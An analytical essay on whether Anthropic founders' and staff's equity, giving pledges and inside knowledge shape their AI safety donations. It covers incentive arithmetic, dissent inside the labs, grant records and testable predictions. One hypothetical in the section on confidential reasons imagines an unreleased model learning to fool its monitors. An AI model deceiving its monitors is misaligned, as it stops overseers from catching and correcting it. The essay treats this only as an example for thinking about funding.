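A founder of Anthropic held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. Under the 80% pledge, $16 billion would go to charity and the founder would keep $4 billion. If Congress passed a safety law that cut the company's value by 20%, the founder would personally lose $0.8 billion and the charitable budget would lose $3.2 billion. Even a founder who cared nothing for personal wealth would have a reason to protect the share price, because most of the loss would fall on the causes the founder wants to support.

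The same calculation applies to employees, and $10 million is an ordinary holding at Anthropic. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than that after the first day of trading. The table assumes a grant of $10 million, reportedly the largest pledge the donation programme allowed, plus the company's full match.

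| Donor | Keeps | Goes to charity | Personal loss if shares fall 20% | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Employee on the early 3-for-1 terms | $5 million | $20 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Employee on the later 1-for-1 terms | $7.5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |

For both the founder and the early employee, the charities lose four times as much as the donor does. The newer employee loses more than their charities do. An appeal to protect the charitable budget should therefore be most persuasive to founders and early staff, who also have the most to give.

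The share price can change these budgets very quickly. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' combined pledge at the last private share price. Less than a month later, the listing price made it worth $112 billion, an increase of roughly $4.7 billion per founder.

An altruistic founder could still have good reason to support the law. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly every $5,000. At that rate, the lost $3.2 billion would have saved 640,000 people. A law that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 12,500 would save as many in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. A founder who takes extinction seriously and thinks the law would help even slightly should therefore accept the loss.

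A financial stake would therefore mainly affect the founder's opinion of whether the law would help. There is little hard evidence on that question, so it is easy to doubt that a given bill would make anyone safer. A person who stands to lose $4 billion, most of it meant for good causes, has a reason to find those doubts convincing.

Direct self-interest is much weaker than it appears from the table, because one grant barely changes the odds that a law will pass. If a founder's gift to a campaign raised the chance of the law by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $40 million, including $8 million of the founder's own money. If an early employee's smaller gift raised the chance by one in 10,000, the employee would lose $100 on average. Few people would turn down a cause they believed in to save $100. For ordinary staff, the critics' case therefore has to rest on how owning shares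 and working among other owners slowly shape what people believe.

The 20% fall is also only an assumption, and some safety laws might raise Anthropic's value by burdening its rivals more. Safety advocacy has costs for shareholders too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its stance on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A donor who cared only about the share price might want the company to talk less about danger. Donors who fund the safety agenda Anthropic promotes may be following the company's views at some cost to their own wealth.

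Some restrictions would matter to shareholders far more than others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as saying that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a limit on automated AI research would hurt the company much more than a rule about publishing safety plans. Grants to groups campaigning for such a limit would therefore be an especially good test of whether shareholders avoid causes that threaten their stock.

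### Selling the shares

Donors can weaken the incentive by selling shares, which gives them less reason to worry about the company's share price. If a founder's charitable fund sold three-quarters of its $16 billion in Anthropic stock and spread the proceeds across unrelated investments, a 20% fall in the stock would cost it $0.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion.

For now the lock-up prevents most share sales, and Congress will probably debate several AI bills before the lock-up ends. Some holders have also had reasons not to sell. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky told a reader that Daniela Amodei did not plan to divest all her equity, partly because it carried important voting rights. The founders now jointly hold a share that gives them votes but no economic stake, so that reason is weaker.

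Diversifying would also give donors less protection against a law that slowed the whole industry. Carlsmith mentioned he already owned other stocks that rise and fall with AI. An ordinary stock-market fund holds the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply the labs, so a donor could sell every Anthropic share and still lose money if governments slowed AI development.

### How shares have affected what people say

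OpenAI's exit agreement, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, once required departing staff not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their shares. It also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence meant approval. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, and donors today face no such direct pressure. There is no known case of a lab penalising an employee for giving money to a critic.

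Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could end humanity. He had been there four months, and staff equity starts to vest after six, so he left without any Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Evidently he thought the public would trust him more without a stake. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a slowdown across the industry could cost him money.

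Coxon's case is weak evidence that shares keep people quiet. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he was not exposing something his colleagues had hidden to protect their stock. Researchers who presumably owned vested shares have also left other labs, particularly Google, with public warnings after years of work. However, the critics are worried about the people who stayed quiet, and nobody can count them.

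### Dissent inside the labs and money from outside

Staff at the labs disagree with their employers more than the critics' argument might suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The report came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when many of the company's staff had just become very rich on paper.

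OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Private doubts don't necessarily lead to donations, and Mills gives no figure for how many employees hold these views. But even a few dissenters could make a large difference to small organisations. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees of Anthropic each hold more than $100 million. PauseAI US hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, so any one of those people could have met its target with 1% of their wealth. Even a tiny share of all safety funding might give groups that want to constrain the labs more money than they have ever had.

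Government money could also dilute the labs' influence. The essayist pointed to growing budgets at the British and American AI safety institutes and at the bodies that enforce the European Union's AI Act, and to new grants from the Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations. Government funding does not depend on Anthropic's share price, but it helps researchers and evaluators more than campaigners, because governments seldom pay people to lobby them for tougher laws.

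### Predictions that could be wrong

The essayist made three predictions for the five years to March 2031:

1. Money from Anthropic equity will supply a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, which the essayist put at more than 40%.
2. Organisations whose published work recommends binding constraints on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will grow more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

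The essayist would concede if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and organisations' findings were leading to binding constraints on Anthropic.

Passing the 40% mark would not take much money. Coefficient Giving made more than $140 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that Coefficient Giving's main donors supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If $140 million was half of the technical total, Anthropic's donors would need to add about $187 million a year to supply 40% of the new total. That is less than 1% of the stock that staff have already pledged, valued at the listing price. The first prediction could easily come true just because these donors are so rich, which would show that the field depended on them but not that they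 had distorted it. Passing 40% is also compatible with part of the essayist's test for being wrong, since Anthropic money could supply 42% of the total and outside money the other 58%.

None of the three predictions can be settled yet, because most of the shares cannot yet be transferred. The second and third are the easiest to track, because American nonprofits publish annual tax returns that give their total revenue, so anyone can record a baseline now and measure growth from it. Returns for 2027, the first year in which most staff can give freely, will mostly appear in 2028. The returns do not name donors to public charities, so researchers will need voluntary disclosures to check the 40% prediction.

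The second prediction has become harder to interpret since the essay appeared. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, so an organisation can now recommend a binding constraint and still agree with the company. A fair test would track groups that want more than Anthropic has endorsed, such as an immediate halt to training.

METR is a poor test case for a different reason. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has been even stricter in practice. If other evaluators accept such gifts, METR could receive less than they do because of its own rule, even if Anthropic's employees were eager to support it.

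## The view that working inside a lab makes for better-informed giving

Lab employees who fund AI safety are at least spending money on something they understand. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their wealth "to make their own industry better", arguing that they work in it every day and nobody knows it better. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people absorbed in one corner of the tech business often have an "ignorance gap" about the problems other communities face, but that gap is smaller when lab staff fund AI safety.

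If Wenar is right, a preference for the employer's kind of research could reflect good judgement. Staff use models that outsiders haven't seen, so they may notice a new failure months before anyone else can study it. They find out which outside papers change how their colleagues train and test models, and which nobody reads. Many can tell whether a technique will still work on a very large model. They also know where their company's safety work is weakest.

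Joe Carlsmith gave a similar reason for joining Anthropic in November 2025. He had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, but he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his plan for making advanced AI safe was still quite abstract. He wanted to find out what carrying it out would take and what he had missed, and he expected to learn "a ton" even if he didn't stay. He also thought labs were unusually well placed to study the most capable models, demonstrate frightening behaviour in them and tell governments what they had found.

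Carlsmith was deciding where to work, though. Donors face the further problem that the people they fund don't have the inside knowledge an employee can use directly.

### Skill, secrets and office politics

Inside knowledge can mean technical skill, private facts about models or an understanding of how the company makes decisions. How much each helps depends on the grant.

| | Technical grants | Policy grants | Watchdogs |
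|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Helps a great deal in judging whether a method will work | Helps in judging whether anyone could measure what a rule limits | Helps in judging whether an audit would catch a problem |
| Private facts about models | Help until public models catch up | Show how urgent a rule is | Show where to look, but the donor can't pass them on |
| Knowledge of how the company decides | Helps in predicting whether the lab will use the results | Helps in predicting which rules would change its behaviour | Helps most, because the donor knows which checks the company could ignore |

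Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit around August 2026, shows how technical skill can help with policy. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) discusses OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. He thinks labs could use these figures to agree on a pace of development, but points out that they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because later training and safety filters also matter. A donor considering a grant for work on such an agreement would want to know that. Plenty of academics and independent researchers could have explained it too, so technical skill is an argument for specialist donors in general, whether or not they have worked at a lab.

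His next point depends more on having worked at a lab. Zarkesh says outsiders may underestimate how much OpenAI gave up by disclosing these figures, because labs guard them very closely. A donor who knew that would take OpenAI's interest in an agreement more seriously.

Of the things lab employees know, private facts about models are the hardest for outsiders to learn. An employee who has seen an unreleased model misbehave knows which kind of research is urgent. This advantage shrinks once outsiders can test a similar model, so an employee who puts shares in a donor-advised fund and waits five years to recommend grants will have lost most of it.

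Knowing how the company makes decisions should help donors most in choosing which watchdogs to fund. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to persuade Anthropic to do anything that might let its rivals get ahead. Someone who has watched those decisions can judge whether a voluntary commitment will survive competition. But few of Anthropic's employees can have seen many such decisions, and even Dario Amodei said he hadn't read the company's draft safety bill.

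### What a former OpenAI researcher funded

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed about $460,000 in grants and explained his reasons for them in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025). Of that, $360,000 was his own money, and the rest came from a budget that Manifund, a grantmaking platform, let him assign. He had just sold some of his OpenAI equity for the first time, and gave more than ten times as much as in any earlier year.

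- He gave $200,000 to people whose research discussions he found especially productive. Half of it went to a researcher named Sahil, and the rest to the Alignment of Complex Systems group and to Janus, who experiments with the behaviour of AI models.
- He gave $125,000 to projects he thought the safety community as a whole should fund: $100,000 for AI safety hackathons and $25,000 for a public debate in London.
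- He described another $120,000 as falling between those two categories. Most of it went to Lightcone, and $20,000 supported conferences on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is.
- The remaining $15,000 went to Palladium, for its thinking on governance and politics.

Ngo's research grants mostly don't resemble OpenAI's safety agenda, which is evidence that lab donors don't simply copy their employer. His policy views are less reassuring to the labs' critics, because he is uninterested in almost all the AI governance work that others in the field fund.

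The list is weaker evidence that lab experience improves giving. Ngo explains most of his choices by his respect for particular people's thinking, which he came to know through conversation. An outside funder could have learned about it the same way. He told a reader that OpenAI had exposed him to exceptional people, and that watching its 2023 boardroom crisis up close had changed how he saw the world, but he didn't connect either experience to a particular grant.

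By the time he published, he also thought he should have halved the hackathon grant and skipped the debate, which together come to $75,000, or 16% of the total. He now plans to spend most of his giving budget on research assistants for his own work, and hopes other people made rich by the labs will do something similar. That could produce unusual research, but it removes the check of having to convince another funder.

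### Staff who paid for scrutiny

Some lab employees have funded groups that want to hold their own industry to account. The clearest case is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that campaigns for outside audits of every frontier lab's safety claims. Miles Brundage, one of its co-founders, had worked at OpenAI for seven years. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he said that nobody forced the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

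AVERI did take gifts from lab staff. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among its funders and says that no donor supplied a majority of the money. He told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want the labs held accountable. If he is right, they were using the kind of knowledge that should make insiders good at choosing watchdogs. But Brundage was speaking for donors whose money he had accepted, and he gave no names or amounts.

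AVERI's plan also avoids one of the problems with private facts. Its proposed audits would give outside auditors secure access to information that the companies don't publish, so an employee worried about an unreleased model could support auditing without revealing anything and leave the auditors to find the problem.

Wenar's caveat supports this sort of grant. He told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure unless accountability covered the whole industry. A donor who accepts that should prefer a group that wants every lab audited over one that advises a single lab.

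Still, the AVERI gifts do not show that staff will oppose their employers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered AVERI free use of their models. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a law requiring independent evaluation, so an Anthropic employee who supports AVERI broadly agrees with the company.

Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's leaked draft bill, is a better test. It says on its *Donate* page that it has received gifts from "rank-and-file employees at all of the frontier AI companies" who strongly want regulation of their industry. It refuses money from lab executives. Encode also gives no names or sums, and a group raising money has good reason to advertise supporters like these. But if the statement is accurate, some staff have paid for lobbying that their employers may not like.

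Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, is a more doubtful example. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page credits him with $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Independent measurement can help people check a lab's claims. But Epoch received the money through Manifund, where people can also assign money that isn't theirs, as Ngo did with his hackathon grant. So the $200,000 may not have come from OpenAI shares.

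Outsiders have also funded all three groups. Coefficient Giving supports AVERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode, and Jaan Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in the same month as Aschenbrenner's grant. Lab staff may have had excellent private reasons for their gifts, but donors didn't need those reasons to choose these groups.

### Judging whether to slow down

A researcher who is very good at finding flaws in models may be no better than anyone else at judging whether governments should slow AI development. That judgement depends partly on how dangerous the models are, which lab staff know something about. But it also depends on whether rival companies would keep an agreement, whether China would join one and whether inspectors could catch cheating, and a machine-learning engineer has no special access to those facts.

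In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith distinguishes learning how to make advanced systems safe from restraining their development until people know how. He wants both, and argues that labs can help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. But he is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business. This matters to donors because research that reveals a danger is worth much less if nobody acts on it.

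Insiders also disagree about what to do. Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future and thinks a wiser world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence, yet he joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned over the same danger. After his resignation, Fortune (2026) described lab employees as "breaking ranks" and asking former colleagues whether they still wanted to build something that could cause a catastrophe. These people had broadly similar technical knowledge, so other beliefs must explain much of their disagreement.

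The *Pacing the Frontier* petition is weak evidence that inside knowledge leads people to favour a slowdown, because employees took little risk in signing it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found senior executives among the signatories, and Axios reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

### Reasons that donors cannot share

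Carlsmith's old team at Open Philanthropy wanted to explain its reasoning clearly enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff could follow it, and then either agree or point out the mistake. Donors who rely on confidential facts can't meet that standard.

Suppose an employee sees an unreleased model learn to fool its monitors and gives $1 million to a group that studies monitoring. The employee can't tell the group which weakness to look for. Other donors don't know whether the gift reflects new evidence or a friendship, so they can't judge whether to follow it. And nobody can correct the donor if the model's behaviour had an innocent explanation.

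Staff can say more than this example might suggest. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic to seek approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He acknowledged that informal social pressure could still affect what he wrote. A commenter on his essay, who had spent much of the year helping colleagues plan their donations, mentioned "very substantial, largely still confidential" arrangements. Outsiders can't check whether those plans are well informed.

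### When immersion feels like learning

Zarkesh believes that working at Anthropic distorted his judgement. He was already questioning whether the company did more good than harm, but he writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Being surrounded by clever, well-meaning people with the same biases had made those biases hard to notice.

His explanation is mostly about how Anthropic and its staff justify their work, rather than about money. Anthropic defends building more powerful models partly by saying that it doesn't trust other companies to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives both the company and its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of rivals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to suspect that their work is harmful, and if OpenAI turns out to be more responsible than they thought, their own part in the race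 becomes harder to defend.

A donor affected in this way would probably undervalue grants that help labs or countries cooperate and overvalue ones that help a trusted lab stay ahead, and selling their shares would not correct this.

Zarkesh's letter is one person's account of his own thinking, and people who quit are more likely than those who stay to decide they had been wrong. He also spent the following three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and people in the media, and may have absorbed some of their assumptions. He still credits Anthropic with doing valuable alignment research, raising awareness of AI's risks and delaying the training of its next frontier model.

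An Anthropic employee made a similar point in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. The employee thought social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more than equity did, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as equity. One reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Another agreed that friends and colleagues might be the bigger problem, but thought staff should both refuse equity and plan for the social bias.

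Carlsmith had at least part of such a plan. He had published his main views before joining, and he meant to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since those views might turn out to be right. Outsiders can compare his earlier essays with whatever he writes or funds later. When he joined, he believed he was more worried about misaligned AI than most Anthropic staff were. If that worry faded, readers could ask what evidence had changed his mind.

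Comparing labs would also help. If Anthropic's staff become steadily more convinced that their company is the most responsible, and OpenAI's staff become just as convinced about theirs, at least one group must be moving away from the truth, even though both feel they are learning.

### What outsiders miss

Funders outside the labs have blind spots too. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving conceded that it controlled a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked new funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as Transformer reported. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) that conversations in Silicon Valley can become insular and make organisations like his look more central than they are. If location matters as much as the Anthropic employee thinks, a grantmaker in San Francisco may share many of lab employees'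 assumptions without having any of their information.

Outsiders have interests too. Campaigners and evaluators need donations, and people who have warned for years that a lab is reckless would be embarrassed to be wrong. Outsiders may also misjudge a company they have never worked for. Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic's staff were prone to groupthink and too confident that the company would put safety first, but found this hard to assess before he joined.

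So it would be a mistake to ignore insiders. A technical funder could ask lab staff whether a method is likely to work and ask other people whether the project deserves money. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, told Asterisk that nobody should set up a family foundation without hiring experts in its field. By that standard, lab staff would be useful advisers on model evaluations, but donors would need different experts for arms control or legislation.

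### Testing whether insiders choose better

If inside knowledge improves giving, projects that insiders chose should turn out more useful than comparable ones. Ngo reviewed some of his own grants, and AVERI, Encode and Epoch only list their supporters, so none of them provides that comparison.

Comparing the results of insiders' and outsiders' grants would be difficult. Berger told Asterisk that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops", and that in the kind of risky giving his organisation favours, perhaps 1% of grants produce nearly all the value. Suppose 1% of outsiders' grants and 2% of insiders' grants were great successes. A group of 50 insider grants would still have a 36% chance of containing no great successes (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 grants from each group.

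The test would be practical if it measured a more common kind of success. Researchers could count how often a rival lab, an auditor or a regulator used a project's results within three years. If that happened to 30% of outsiders' projects and 45% of insiders' (again, invented figures), about 160 grants from each group would be enough to detect the difference. The donor's own lab should not count as a user, since it may adopt work simply because its staff like it. Researchers would also have to match projects by size, subject and access to models, because friends at a lab may help a group do better work.

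Donors could also make their private reasons testable. On the day of a grant, an employee could write down what they expect the project to find and why it matters, and leave the note with someone the lab trusts. The lab could release the note once the relevant model was public. Outsiders could then check whether the donor had known about a real problem before they did.

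## The view that the donors held these beliefs before they were rich

Many people at Anthropic cared about AI safety and gave to charity years before they owned any of its shares. If they joined because they already thought experiments on the most capable models were the best way to make AI safe, they would probably fund such experiments even without a fortune in stock. Their giving would then show a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins a group rather than by what the group does to its members.

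Selection alone could produce a large lean towards lab-style research. In an invented example, 200 people care about AI safety, and half of them favour lab-style research. Twenty of those 100 join a lab, but only five of the other 100 do. Supporters of lab-style research then make up 80% of those who joined (20 of 25) and about 46% of those who didn't (80 of 175). If everyone later gives an equal sum to the work they favour, the share going to lab-style research will be about 34 percentage points higher among the lab's donors than among the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind.

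### What the founders did before Anthropic existed

Dario Amodei's giving is the best documented. In June 2010, while he was a graduate student in physics, he described how he had chosen where to send $10,000 in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, a post on the charity evaluator GiveWell's blog. He didn't mention AI. He had given to organisations working in poor countries since 2006, and his focus had "always been on developing-world health interventions".

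Amodei was choosing between VillageReach, which improved the delivery of childhood vaccines, and Stop TB, which gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that preventing a death cost about $545 through VillageReach and $150 to $750 through Stop TB. Amodei thought an adult's death two or three times as bad as an infant's, so by his own values Stop TB was the better bargain. He chose VillageReach anyway, because he could follow each step from the delivery of a vaccine to the child who received it, while Stop TB's money passed through layers of government that he couldn't inspect. Someone who wants to follow each step in this way might well prefer an experiment on a model to a theory about future agents, or to a political campaign whose effects are hard to trace.

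Other early evidence is thinner. Amodei and Amanda Askell were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, at least six years before Anthropic began in 2021. Ben Mann, another co-founder, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", as Transformer noted. A friend from Amodei's student days remembers him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives were worth one human life, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* profile.

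None of this shows what kind of AI safety work the founders favoured. A better clue is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that Amodei wrote with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, and four other colleagues. It proposed problems that researchers could study through experiments on the machine-learning systems of the time. One was scalable oversight, which Anthropic still lists among its priorities for outside researchers. Amodei already worked for a company that built AI, so he was not disinterested, but he had no Anthropic shares to protect.

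The circle's doubts about more theoretical groups go back even further. In June 2010 a GiveWell post, apparently by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI but did not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors (GiveWell, 2010). That institute later became MIRI, one of the groups that Transformer expected Anthropic money not to reach. If Karnofsky advised against funding MIRI today, critics might suspect that his household's stake in Anthropic had influenced him, but he seems to have held much the same opinion eleven years before the company existed. He had also known Amodei for years by the time Anthropic was founded. GiveWell (2012) took notes of a conversation that December with Amodei and with Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the 2016 agenda with him.

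### Early pledges and hiring

By March 2025, the founders had spoken publicly of giving away 80% of their equity. Fortune (2025) had put Anthropic's value at $60 billion the month before. So they did not make the promise in response to a trillion-dollar windfall, though $60 billion was already enough to make each of them very rich. Their pledge shows how much they intend to give, but not whether they would fund a group that wanted to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

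Early staff pledges have the same limitation, and the company's generous match gave people a financial reason to sign up. Anthropic may also have looked for people who wanted to give. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) reports that a former employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said he would, without knowing whether the job depended on it. If Anthropic asked many candidates this question, it would have attracted committed donors but also encouraged some people to promise more than they had planned. The employee left before he received any shares, so nobody learned whether he would have followed through.

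Transformer found some evidence that Anthropic still attracts effective altruists. Nearly 30 of its employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of them were recruiters, and the group was a tiny part of a staff that had reached about 5,300 by November. The idea that Anthropic attracted people who already held these beliefs is therefore more convincing for the founders and first employees than for the thousands who joined later.

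Mann argues that his colleagues still care more about the mission than about money. In a July 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter (*Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025), he said Anthropic had lost fewer people than many rivals when Meta offered researchers packages of around $100 million. He said people at Anthropic thought the best they could hope for at Meta was money, while at Anthropic it was a chance to affect humanity's future. They may well have meant it, but they also had a financial reason to stay. Anthropic stock worth $4 million at the $60 billion valuation would have been worth up to $100 million at the listing, before dilution.

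### Malaria nets and pauses

Early beliefs clearly help to explain why people at an AI company would pay for malaria nets or campaign against factory farming, since neither benefits a lab. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received "much more money than AI" from the movement for many years.

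However, such gifts are a poor test of the financial explanation. Buying malaria nets doesn't hurt the lab's share price, so a donor who wanted to protect that price could still buy them. Such a donor might even be more comfortable funding global health than the lab's critics. A better test is whether donors choose AI groups that the lab could easily accept or groups that would slow it down.

The early record contains almost no evidence about that choice. In 2010 nobody had to decide whether to pause the training of large language models, and a person who liked VillageReach could have ended up on either side. The founders' views on regulation also changed afterwards. Between June 2025 and September 2026 Amodei went from asking for transparency rules to calling for a coordinated slowdown, while his stake in Anthropic grew enormously in value. Neither his early beliefs nor a simple wish to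 protect his shares can explain the timing of that change.

### Comparing the same people before and after

The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic offer a partial comparison. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there reportedly worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, gives this account and also describes how Amodei pressed for checks on research that might be dangerous to publish.

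So Amodei had put safety ahead of a company's funding before Anthropic existed. He has since put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25%, while leading a company that trains increasingly powerful models. Critics may think he became less cautious once he owned the company. But he had also long feared that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and that fear, rather than money, could have led him to compete with them.

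Mann's recollections support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. He says the founders left because they felt that safety "wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI. He recalls that Altman used to describe the company as three tribes, devoted to safety, research and the startup, which had to keep one another in check. Mann thought that was the wrong approach for a company whose stated mission was safe AI. But he was speaking more than four years later, when he was a co-founder of a competitor and had a large stake in it. He had also worked on GPT-3 and built demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise $1 billion from Microsoft. Even before they had their own lab, the founders evidently believed in making frontier AI safer by building it.

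Karnofsky has the longest public record. After he joined Anthropic in January 2025, he gave Wiblin a list of 39 projects he wanted people to take on, and said that AI safety, once largely theorising, now had plenty of concrete work with clear goals. That fits his apparent reluctance in 2010 to recommend the Singularity Institute. His preference for concrete work looks stable, but nobody can say how it would have developed if his wife had not co-founded Anthropic.

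Jacob Coxon's case shows that early concern can also lead people out of a lab. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared advanced AI and belonged to a network of like-minded people before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel, an AI developer hostile to that network, meant this as a criticism. If he is right about the dates, Coxon and many of the colleagues who stayed began with similar fears, so their different choices must have come from something else, such as how much good each of them thought a safety-minded lab could do.

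A proper test would follow people who joined labs and similar people who didn't. If support for a pause fell from 40% to 20% among those who joined and from 60% to 50% among the others, selection could explain the initial gap between the groups. But selection on their original views could not explain why support fell by 10 points more among those who joined. Shares might explain the difference, but so might colleagues or inside knowledge. Researchers could begin to separate these causes by studying people who joined a lab but gave up or sold their equity.

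### The dispute over Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

The Amodeis now distance themselves from effective altruism. Dario said in a 2023 podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Shultz (2026) thinks the siblings are being dishonest. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, he contrasts these remarks with Daniela and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism".

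Some effective altruists were angry too. They pointed out that Dario had shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano while advising Open Philanthropy, and that three members of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board had strong links to the movement or to charities it supports. They argued that each of Daniela's statements might be defensible, but that together they would mislead a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic.

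Her defenders replied that people can share a movement's values without joining its social circle, and that much of the evidence was more than ten years old. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought that the quotes were misleading on their own and that Anthropic was closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but also that journalists can make anyone look bad by picking through old statements. The label is also a political liability. eNCA reports that a White House memo accused the movement of caring more about shrimp than families, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, counts its organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

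Whether the label "effective altruist" fits the Amodeis hardly matters for predicting their donations, but the selection explanation has a problem either way. If they have sincerely moved away from effective altruism, what Dario wrote in 2010 is a poor guide to what he will fund now. If they have not, they have not been fully frank about their beliefs, and outsiders should put less weight on what they say about their motives. Their actual grants would be better evidence than Dario's 2010 writing or the Amodeis' statements about their motives.

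### Sincere beliefs and shared mistakes

A donor can sincerely hold a belief for years and still have a conflict of interest. Suppose someone decided in 2016 that experiments on real models were the most useful safety research, and by 2026 the evidence suggested that governments should stop training runs until researchers caught up. Admitting the change would be awkward for anyone, and for someone with $100 million in shares it would also be expensive. The shares could make that person slower to revise the belief, even though they did not create it. Kathleen Stock remarks that, as a utilitarian, you can often "convince yourself that self-serving actions are for the general good". This is easiest when you reached the convenient conclusion honestly long ago.

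One Anthropic employee considered committing all of their equity to charity, or refusing it, mainly so that the company would have someone who was visibly unbiased. The employee settled on pledging half, and doubted that the shares affected their decisions much.

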